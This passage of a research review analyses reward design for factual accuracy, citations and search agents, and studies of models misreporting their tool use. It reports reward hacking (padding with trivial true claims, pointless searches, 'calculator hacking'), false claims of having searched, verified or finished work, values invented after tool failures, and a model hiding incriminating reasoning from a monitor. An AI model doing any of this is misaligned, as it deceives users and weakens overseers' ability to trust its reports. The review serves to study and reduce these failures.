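| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the general LLM judge made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating of the answer by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training with the binary reward kept most of the true detail. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" to over half the questions. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its share of right answers fell from about 20% to 18%.

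In both methods, only the grader searches, so the trained model still answers from memory. Its answers may be more accurate, but the user still has no source for them.

### What the two rewards pay for a date

The rewards differ sharply on a question that calls for one fact. The table shows them for the lighthouse example, assuming the grader reads correctly and leaving out the terms for detail and quality.

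| Answer | Date in the retrieved pages | F/(T + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 (true) | 1874 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1871 (false) | 1874 | 0 | 0 |
| 1871 (false) | None | 0 | 1 |
| 1847 (false) | 1847 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1874 (true) | 1847 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Any | 0 | 1 |

Under the claim-counting term, "I don't know" scores the same as a false date, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found the same fault in most benchmarks. The fault matters less for long answers, which the method was designed for.

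The binary reward has the opposite weakness, which is that it favours abstaining. Abstaining always earns 1, while an answer that the pages can confirm or contradict earns 1 only if it is right, so a model could maximise this reward by never answering. The KL penalty limits this, as does a rule that stops training if the score on any of ten general tests falls by more than 10%. The binary reward also fails to penalise an invented date when the retrieved pages don't give the real one. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting up to ten relevant pages for each training question and dropping questions with fewer than three, but a page on the right subject may still omit the date.

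### True but useless claims

A model can raise its share of supported claims by making fewer claims, making vaguer ones, or adding true statements that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw the last of these in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

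The researchers expected a reward for accuracy alone to shorten answers, but in their ablation it raised the number of supported claims, perhaps partly because of the 1 in the reward's denominator. However, the win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding the detail term lowered it further, since general statements are an easy way to add supported claims. Adding the quality term brought the win rate back above 50%, but not when the weight on detail was high.

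A later reproduction was less encouraging about relevance terms. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined the FactGRPO reward, which also combines counts of supported and total claims with a relevance term. That term contributed little, so true claims received as much reward whether or not they addressed the question. A relevance term therefore needs enough weight to offset the reward for irrelevant claims, and the right weight may differ between models and tasks.

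The binary reward discourages filler, but with a weak KL penalty the model avoided errors by giving short answers that contained almost no information. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also found that training on plain VeriScore led to superficial, high-level statements, which fits that model's low AlpacaEval score. They don't mention using a quality term like the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, so their comparison may understate how well claim counting can work.

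Other designs change how much each claim is worth:

- *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, points out that padding dilutes the measured error rate. Two false claims among ten make 20%, but ten more true and trivial ones bring this down to 10%. Its reward therefore penalises errors in central diagnostic statements more heavily than errors in marginal ones.
- *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the share of claims that are verifiable, which should discourage vagueness.
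- *FARCA* (2026) applies the score for each fact to the words that state it, so one false date need not count against the correct sentences around it.

Better verification cannot fully make up for an incomplete list of desired features. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied graders that check answers against such a list. Even when the grader applied the list correctly, training could raise the score while making answers less accurate, less relevant or wordier, because the list did not cover those faults.

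Verification also takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that computing a VeriScore reward took an average of about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens. The paper's alternative uses checklists prepared in advance and needs no searches during training. This takes much less computation, but the grader can catch only what the checklists and its own training cover.

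### Rewards for the citations themselves

When a model searches and cites, a grader can check each claim against the passage cited for it. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, scores a cited claim 1 if the passage fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it. An uncited claim scores 1 if the grader thinks it needs no citation and 0 otherwise, so the model cannot avoid checks by leaving claims such as dates uncited. A separate term rewards citations to passages the model retrieved.

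*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines two similar parts:

citation reward = 0.6 × F₁ + 0.4 × format

F₁ combines how completely and how accurately the citations support the claims. Under these weights, an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4. The judge's instructions are also lenient. A statement counts as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the passage, and as partially supported even if a small part contradicts the passage. A sentence that gets the lighthouse's height, colour and position right but the year wrong might earn at least half marks.

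Such rewards also invite a model to cite as many pages as possible, a habit that voters in Search Arena appeared to like even when the citations were irrelevant. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, therefore count at most 20 cited pages per answer. They split a complex question into single facts and give credit for each fact only if the answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. This credit applies only when the final answer is right. Their larger model scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, compared with 18.9% for one trained on final answers alone. That score measures correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the citations. (Rewards for the search process itself raise further questions.)

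### What the chosen passage leaves out

A rater who reads only a quotation depends on the model to choose it fairly. Suppose a local history page reads: "The port's first light opened in 1871. The present lighthouse replaced it in 1874." If a model asked when the lighthouse opened answers 1871 and quotes only the first sentence, it may well convince a rater, although the next sentence would have exposed the mistake. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the rater still sees only part of what happened, and the hidden part is now the rest of the page and any other pages the model read.

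Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They had already noticed WebGPT accepting assumptions built into questions. They also worried that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may rely on it too much. Both founding papers suggest debate as a remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim, but neither tested it.

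Weak sources are a harder problem for automated graders. If the grader retrieves the tourist board's page, both factuality rewards favour 1847 and penalise the true date. Menick and colleagues point out that a list of approved sources would help only partly, because even good sources contain errors and no list covers every subject. A second page with the same date adds little evidence if its writer copied the first.

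*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a grader that uses the whole search record to assess whether the sources are independent and how the answer handles conflicts between them. Training on this reward alone, with the retrieved pages held fixed, raised the average grade given by a separate judge from 2.83 to 4.19. In the lighthouse example, such a grader should favour an answer that reports both 1847 and 1874 and explains which source is closer to the records, but it can do so only if the search has found both dates.

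## What does a search agent learn when only its final answer is scored?

A search agent is a language model that can search, read the results and then answer. Developers can train one to imitate good searches, but it is hard to collect enough good examples. In 2025, several research groups instead let the model search as it liked and gave it an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that models can learn to search from such rewards alone, although researchers had not yet studied the design choices in depth. One of these systems, *ReSearch* (2025), used no worked examples of reasoning.

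### How Search-R1 works

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small, openly available Qwen2.5 models to alternate between reasoning and searching. Each practice attempt runs as follows:

1. The model reads the question and reasons about it in writing.
2. If it needs information, it writes a search query between two markers.
3. The software pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best passages into the text.
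4. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers. It can take at most four such actions.
5. The software compares the final answer with the answer key. The reward is 1 if they match exactly and 0 otherwise.

The instructions let the model answer directly if it needs no outside knowledge. Jin and colleagues chose not to encourage it to search because they wanted to see what it would learn from the reward alone.

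When the model searches, its attempt includes Wikipedia passages that it did not write. The researchers masked these passages by giving each piece of text a factor of 1 in the training calculation if the model wrote it and 0 if the search engine supplied it. The model can still read and use the passages, but training does not teach it to reproduce them. With the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 43.1% of questions, averaged over seven test sets, compared with 34.3% without it.

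The same model scored 30.4% with a single search before answering and no further training. After reinforcement learning without a search engine, it scored 27.6%. When trained with a search engine, the model searched more often as training went on. Its score fell from 43.1% to 40.0% when it received five passages per search instead of three. Jin and colleagues suspect that a model can learn from irrelevant passages that retrieved text is often not worth using.

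One of their examples asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The model trained without search decided that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the perfume and found that the singer was Britney Spears, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search, on McComb. The researchers describe this as self-verification, but it looks more like confusion than a check, because the model's stated reason was that it still needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was.

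### Why a recalled answer earns as much as a researched one

One of the training algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average across those attempts, then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the Port Ellery question four times. It finds 1874 on the harbour authority's page, answers 1874 from memory, answers 1871 from memory, and copies 1847 from the tourist board's page. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Both correct answers score half a point above average, so training reinforces the search and the recall equally. It also discourages the search that led to 1847 as much as the wrong guess of 1871.

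The model therefore learns to search more only because, over many questions, attempts that include a search are right more often. If the model recalls 1874 on every attempt, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO makes searching neither more nor less likely.

### When does a search pay?

A short calculation shows when a model that maximises its reward should search. Let p be the probability that its answer from memory is right, q the probability that its answer after a search is right, and c the cost of the search, measured in marks. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering from memory earns p on average and searching first earns q − c. Searching pays when

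q − p > c

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ marks. Answering from memory earns

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

and searching first earns q(1 + λ) − λ − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that searching pays when

(q − p)(1 + λ) > c

This holds as long as answering from memory has a higher expected score than abstaining, which requires p to exceed λ/(1 + λ), the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. Below that threshold, an agent that doesn't search does best to abstain for 0 marks, so searching is worthwhile when q(1 + λ) − λ exceeds c.

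As an illustration with invented numbers, take p = 0.7, q = 0.9 and c = 0.25.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer from memory | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, searching gains 0.2 marks, less than the 0.25 needed to make it worthwhile, so the model should answer from memory even though it will be wrong three times in ten. With a penalty of 1, searching gains 0.4 marks and is worthwhile. The model should switch to searching once the penalty, λ, exceeds 0.25.

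Search-R1's reward includes no penalty (λ = 0) and no deduction for searching (c = 0), so searching raises the expected reward whenever q is even slightly higher than p. On this reasoning, a model should learn to search on nearly every question where searching helps at all, unless something else in the training offsets the gain.

### Searching when memory would do

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent from scratch with an outcome reward. By step 50, the agent was searching on almost every question. Eventually, nearly half of its searches were redundant, meaning that it already had enough evidence when it made them.

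Tang and colleagues then tested three outcome-trained models on seven sets of questions. All three models searched on every question they could have answered from memory. This is more searching than the calculation predicts, since a search gains nothing when memory is already right. Tang and colleagues explain that the reward does not depend on whether a search was necessary, so the model learns to search by default.

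"Unnecessary" here means unnecessary for getting the answer right. If a model recalls 1874 and opens the harbour authority's page to make sure, Tang and colleagues would count the search as waste, but that search also lets the model check its answer. The high search rate may therefore help a user who wants a source, provided that the model compares its answer with what it finds, which an outcome reward doesn't require.

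### Shortcuts on longer questions

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to search too little. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on questions that chain about ten facts. One question starts with a charity that raises money for three hospitals, moves to a city known for its stone buildings, and finally asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s (the St. Lawrence Parks Commission).

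An agent trained only on outcomes answered this question correctly after 21 rounds, mostly by working from the last few clues. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul for the city, which was Kingston, Ontario, but never settled on one. Its explanation left out the charity and hospitals. An agent also rewarded for evidence took 41 rounds and cited pages for every step. An outcome reward would score both attempts the same.

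The shortcut failed on a test question about the nationality of a journalist who had researched a novel with a spy's help. The outcome-trained agent never identified the spy. It picked David Ignatius, an American journalist and novelist, and answered "American", citing a page that describes him as American. The correct answer was "Australian". The cited page supported the claim about Ignatius but had nothing to do with the spy.

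Zhang and colleagues also compared agents on questions that every agent solved within the same length limit. The table gives averages per question for their larger model. The questions contained 10.1 facts on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Facts for which the answer names everyone and everything involved | Of these, supported by the cited pages | Also connected to the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
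| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Outcome reward plus evidence credit | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Outcome training reduced the agent's number of supported facts. It also raised the number of facts that the answer fully identified but the cited pages did not support, calculated by subtraction, from 1.8 to 2.2. The agent that received evidence credit had 1.6 such facts.

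This is the closest the study comes to measuring hallucinations, but it gives no separate rate for them. An unsupported fact may be true, or may appear on a page that the agent read but did not cite. The differences are also small. The stronger point is that the reward cannot penalise an invented step if the final answer is right, whether or not outcome training increases hallucinations.

The harm from these shortcuts appeared when the agents could use more tokens than in training, which limited each attempt to 64,000. At that limit, outcome training raised the larger agent's score on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, from 12.2% to 16.0%. With 128,000 tokens, however, outcome training lowered the score from 20.5% to 18.9%. Results on three other tests at the longer length were mixed.

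Outcome rewards led to more searching in Tang and colleagues' experiments and eventually to less in Zhang and colleagues'. An implicit penalty for searching probably explains much of the difference. In simple question answering, an unnecessary search barely affects the model's expected reward. On the longer questions, an attempt that ran over the limit earned zero, so every extra search carried some risk, and c was above zero even though the reward included no explicit penalty for searching. Zhang and colleagues' agents also had more searching to cut, because they had first learned from examples of long searches.

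### A bonus for searching

Researchers have tried changing the reward in at least three ways. The most direct is to pay the model for searching. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, use

reward = F1 + 0.1 if the model searched at least once and F1 is above 0

where F1 measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the answer key, from 0 to 1. The model must also write a short evidence note after each search. If the final answer scores zero but the right answer appears somewhere in the notes, the model earns 0.2.

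A model could earn the bonus with a pointless search. If it recalls 1874, enters any query and then answers 1874, it gets 1.1 marks instead of 1, because the rule doesn't require the query to be relevant or the model to use the results. Training similarly rewarded superficial browsing in OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The credit for notes has a similar weakness, because the model writes them and nobody compares them with the retrieved pages. A note that listed 1847, 1871 and 1874 as possible dates would earn 0.2 even if the model then chose the wrong one. Notes can also include claims that the search results don't support. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a comparison model retrieved irrelevant pages, wrote a note dating an actress's film debut to 1986, and gave that wrong year as its answer.

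SIGHT still did well on the usual measures. With the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models, it gave exactly the right answer to 37.3% of questions with an average of 1.71 searches, compared with 32.4% and 2.18 searches for Search-R1. SIGHT gives the bonus only once, no matter how many times the model searches, which makes its lower number of searches less surprising.

SIGHT also changes how the model explores during training. It measures how much each search result raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer:

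gain = log P(answer with the result) − log P(answer without it)

A low gain triggers a hint to reconsider the search, and a high gain starts a new attempt from that point. The average score fell from 37.3% to 35.7% without the hints, to 36.4% without the extra attempts, and to 36.5% without the reward for notes. Zhong and colleagues do not report a version without the 0.1 search bonus, so we can't tell whether it helped.

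### A penalty for needless searches

Tang and colleagues instead penalise searches that the model did not need. With a flat penalty on every search, the model stopped making searches it needed, accuracy fell below that of ordinary outcome training, and training collapsed at around step 250.

Their alternative, SAAS, first estimates whether the model needs to search. It gives the model eight attempts at each question, four with search and four without, and puts the question in one of three categories:

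- **No search needed:** at least two of the four attempts from memory are right. A right answer then loses 0.05 marks for every search.
- **Search needed:** no attempt from memory is right, but at least one with search is. A right answer loses 0.05 marks for each search beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used.
- **Undetermined:** everything else. Searches are free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after the model has learned to search without it. Repeating the estimates throughout training matters because the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

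The table compares outcome training with SAAS on the seven test sets.

| Model | Accuracy | Searches per question | Questions searched needlessly | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% | 15.6% → 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% | 15.4% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% | 13.3% → 6.1% |

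The method cut searches by 43% to 67%. Accuracy fell a little in all three cases, although Tang and colleagues say it was maintained. Both main parts of the method seem to help. For the smallest model, penalising searches from the start lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, and estimating the need for search only once, before training, lowered it to 42.8%.

The label "no search needed" is the weak point, because it requires only two right answers out of four. A model that recalls a date correctly only half the time would still meet that standard in 69% of cases (11 out of 16). It would then score 1 for recalling 1874 and 0.95 for checking it.

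On average, a penalty of 0.05 should not discourage a useful search. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, answering after one search still scores an average of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86 marks, compared with 0.7 from memory. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. When every attempt in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the number of searches, and rescaling turns that small difference into a strong push towards searching less.

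Accuracy fell to 43.0% when Tang and colleagues used a stricter standard that required all four attempts from memory to be right. They suggest that stricter labels are less stable. The drop is puzzling, because fewer questions should have met this standard and the model should have searched more freely. Chance variation between training runs may partly explain it.

The minimum number of searches can also be a misleading standard. If an agent searches once, learns little and guesses correctly, the minimum becomes one. The agent would then lose marks on another attempt for using a second search to find the date.

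### Credit for evidence behind a right answer

Zhang and colleagues call their method citation-aware rubric rewards, or CaRR. It combines the outcome reward with their credit for supported facts that connect to the final answer:

reward = (1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × evidence

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence score is the share of facts that the attempt establishes, divided by the highest share of any attempt in its group. The main experiments use α = 0.3.

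Suppose that four attempts at a ten-fact question turn out as follows.

| Final answer | Facts established | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 1.00 |
| Right | 4 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 8 | 0 |

A right answer with no evidence still earns 0.7 marks. The average here is about 0.64, so training would slightly reinforce the lucky guess. If the fourth attempt had matched the first, the average would have been about 0.89 and training would have discouraged the guess. The method therefore discourages guessing mainly on questions the agent usually gets right. On hard questions, where right answers are rare, a lucky guess can still score above the average and be reinforced.

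The next table gives the scores of the smaller model, averaged over four tests with the longer limit of 128,000 tokens.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (α = 0) | 28.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 30.8% |
| α = 0.3 | 36.6% |
| α = 0.5 | 32.4% |
| α = 0.3, without requiring the answer to name everyone and everything involved | 34.3% |
| α = 0.3, without requiring facts to connect to the final answer | 31.9% |
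| α = 0.3, with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

When the researchers stopped requiring facts to be connected to the answer, the agent learned to collect credit for unrelated ones. Giving wrong answers credit for their evidence did more harm, especially early in training, when right answers were scarce and well-documented wrong ones stood out. SIGHT also rewards some wrong answers, but only when the right answer appears in the model's notes, and it apparently avoids this problem.

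CaRR does not penalise irrelevant citations within its limit of 20 cited pages, which is far above the four or so that agents typically used. The judge, another language model, also compares each fact with all the cited pages, so an agent could attach a citation to the wrong sentence and still receive full credit. A reader who followed the link would then not find the claim there. In a small check against human assessments of 164 facts from ten attempts, the judge was 95.1% accurate in deciding whether the cited pages supported a fact.

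The method needs questions that divide neatly into facts, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it may not transfer directly to open-ended ones. Its logic can still be applied to the lighthouse example. The table below compares the rewards, assuming that the model searches at most once, that its memory of the date is right in at least two of four attempts, that another attempt in the group has found and cited the date, and that the model gets no credit for notes.

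| What the model does | Outcome reward only | With SIGHT's search bonus | With SAAS's search penalty | With CaRR's evidence credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 1874 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Recalls 1874 and runs an irrelevant search | 1 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Reads 1874 on the harbour authority's page and cites it | 1 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Recalls 1871 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches, finds nothing and says so | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

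Only the evidence credit distinguishes a useful search from a pointless one, because the search bonus raises the reward for both and the penalty lowers it for both. None of the four rewards gives any credit for honestly reporting that the search failed, so all of them leave the model with an incentive to guess when it finds nothing.

### When is memory good enough?

A model has little reason to look up the capital of Germany. If its memory is right 99% of the time and a search would raise this to 99.5%, the search adds an average of 0.005 × (1 + λ) marks. If each search deducts 0.25 marks, searching is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is more than 49 marks. Searching can even lower accuracy because irrelevant results may distract the model, as Tang and colleagues point out. When it does (q < p), no penalty for wrong answers can make the search worthwhile.

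The SAAS results support this case for simple questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, SAAS cut the 7-billion-parameter model's searches from 2.26 to 0.56 per question, and accuracy barely changed, from 73.9% to 74.0%. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, SAAS cut searches from 3.02 to 0.96, but accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%.

Across the three models, outcome training used about 120 to 160 more searches than SAAS for each additional right answer. At one cent a search, the rate on OpenAI's price list, each additional right answer costs about $1.20 to $1.60, before the cost of processing the results. That is very little for a question about the dose of a drug, though it may be too much for a trivia question.

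All this assumes that the model can tell when its memory is reliable. SAAS measures this with an answer key during training, but once in use the model must rely on its own estimate. That estimate was far from exact, since the trained models still searched needlessly on about half of the questions they could have answered from memory. Failing to search when memory is wrong is worse for the user, who receives a plainly stated 1871 and no sign that the model should have checked.

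The calculation also treats two right answers as equally valuable even if only one comes with a source. If a source is worth v marks to the user, searching pays when

(q − p)(1 + λ) + v > c

In the earlier illustration with no penalty for errors, searching fell 0.05 marks short of being worthwhile, so any v above 0.05 would justify it. Someone settling a bet about the lighthouse may not care about the source, while a historian who has to cite the date may value the source more than the answer. A pure outcome reward sets v to zero for both.

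## Why do models say they searched or verified when they did not?

A search agent records its tool calls, but most users read only its answer, which can be wrong about what the agent did as well as about the facts. A chatbot may claim to have looked up the Port Ellery lighthouse when it ran no search, or fail to mention that its search found nothing. OpenAI has looked for such false reports in real ChatGPT conversations. One kind, which it calls calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

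### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had searched the web. Suppose a user asks how long a lighthouse has been in service. The model could recall that it opened in 1874, enter "2026 − 1874" in the browser tool, and present the result, 152 years, as something it had looked up. Anyone who only counted browser calls would record this as a search, so they would have to read the query to see that the model never consulted a page.

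*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. SIGHT's search bonus has a similar loophole, since any query earns it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, lists the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name hints at a second reason for the behaviour, that a calculation gives the model nothing to cite. Neither document describes the reward in detail.

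### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues wanted to find such behaviour before a model's release. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, with tools that imitate the real ones.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
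4. Have a language model label each known kind. Its frequency in the sample is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations and compare.

One advantage of simulated conversations is that they give the new model few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records to classify, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

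Williams and colleagues concluded in retrospect that the audit would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. They accept that finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a harder test. The researchers finalized them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives the results for six kinds of false report, per 100,000 replies.

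| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
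| Presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 behaviours tracked. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The forecast for misreported tool results was within 5% of the observed rate, even though that rate had tripled.

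Williams and colleagues attribute the calculator error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate the possible causes, they replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. They estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. This is plausible for a behaviour that depends on how the browser tool works, but the same simulation predicted other misreports about tools very well, so the fault did not affect all tool use equally.

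An inaccurate simulation can also weaken the audit. In planning their study, the researchers assumed an audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in its sample. At a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, finding ten cases would take about 28,000 replies on average, compared with nearly 590,000 at the simulated rate of 1.7.

These false reports are rare as a share of all replies. GPT-5.4 misreported a tool result about once in 480 replies and used the calculator trick about once in 2,800. But most replies may not involve a tool, so the rate among answers that depend on a search could be much higher. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's programming interface.

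Even so, the increases matter because OpenAI had said publicly, in the GPT-5.4 card, that an earlier round of simulated results suggested very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Two kinds of false report about tools then occurred at roughly three times the rate seen with GPT-5.2. OpenAI did not define "very significant". Rates can also drift while a single model is in use, partly because OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions.

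### When the search tool is broken

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test where the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but has no search tool. The model fails if its final message does not mention that the tool was unavailable. A second test uses coding tasks and counts misleading statements in the final message, such as false reports that the model completed an action, verified its work or is still working in the background.

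OpenAI's text compares failure rates at the highest reasoning setting. The table shows how many times higher the older model's rate was in each pair.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool | 10 | nearly 16 | nearly 3 |
| Reports about coding work | 4 | nearly 8 | more than 3 |

OpenAI used slightly updated versions of the tests for the last two columns, so the table does not show that GPT-6 Sol is more candid than Astra.

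The text does not give the failure rates. A tenfold difference could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50% of the time and Astra 5%, or that they failed 1% and 0.1% of the time. If Astra's rate were 5%, a user would have good reason to doubt that a search had worked just because Astra reported no failure. At 0.1%, the user would have much less reason to doubt it. The ratios also do not show how the models compare at the lower reasoning settings.

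The search test also counts both omissions and false claims as failures. A model might answer "1874" from memory without mentioning the missing tool, or it might write "I checked the harbour authority's website" when it did not. The false claim gives the user a false reason to trust the date.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misleading reports, and ran both tests without the standing instructions its own products use to discourage such reports. The failure rates should therefore be higher than in ordinary use.

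OpenAI does give absolute rates for more realistic work. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, with another language model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra, a relative fall of 30%. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI lists exaggerated confidence and false claims of success as typical examples, and flags for deception were among those that fell. The improvement on ordinary work therefore looks much smaller than the tenfold and fourfold ratios suggest.

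Part of that improvement may also come from how it was measured. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The broken-search test avoids the chain-of-thought problem because it depends on what the model tells the user.

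### When the tool reports success but returns nothing useful

A search tool can also fail less obviously, by reporting success but returning an empty page. In the preprint *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how models report such failures. They wrote 1,024 questions about invented company records, such as the balance of a particular account. The software forced the model to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable, however often the model tried again.

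The study counts a response as dishonest if the model gives a value that the tool's output cannot support, without any warning, or if it declines to answer but gives a false reason. For example, the model might claim to have no access to account balances when its tool exists to look them up. An honest response would say that the tool returned an unreadable value.

The main results cover 688 of the questions. They leave out the other 336, which asked for information outside the tool's stated purpose, because a model could truthfully refuse those on that ground. When instructed to base its answer on the tool's output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 97 of the 688 questions (14.10%), and 96 of those responses asserted a value.

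| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message (server failure or timeout) | 0% |
| "Success", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", with the necessary field missing | 14.0% |
| "Success", with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "Success", with garbled characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
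| "Success", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

All 97 dishonest responses came after the tool had reported success. The highest rate, 45.3%, applies only to redacted values, and the average across the six kinds of false success was 18.8%.

The word "dishonest" is too strong for some of these cases. Sethi and colleagues count a response as a fabrication if it repeats the tool's unusable output as the answer. A reply that the account balance is "[REDACTED]" would therefore count the same as an invented balance of $4,182.30, although few readers would take "[REDACTED]" for a sum of money. They do not report how many responses were of each kind, so the 45.3% may include many that would not mislead anyone.

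The results also call for caution because a larger model from the same family judged the responses, and one person checked only 30 of them. The main model dates from 2025. Three other models also fabricated more when told to rely on the tool's output, but their tests covered fewer conditions. Because the test forces a tool call and guarantees that it fails, it is unsuitable for estimating how often such errors occur in real use. The contrast between signalled and unsignalled failures is more convincing than the overall rate because it is large and also appeared under the other instructions in the breakdown. Under those instructions, errors led to dishonest responses at most 1.2% of the time.

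### Does the model know that its report is false?

OpenAI calls misreported tool results "Lying About Tools", but its definition covers any misstatement of a tool's output, including misreadings. A false report can arise without any intention to deceive. It has at least three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same answer.

#### A reward for appearing to check

Training can favour a false report of checking if the grader cannot see the trace. In the earlier example based on Lang and colleagues' theory, a rater who could not see a failed search valued a guessed date at 6 and an honest report at 4.

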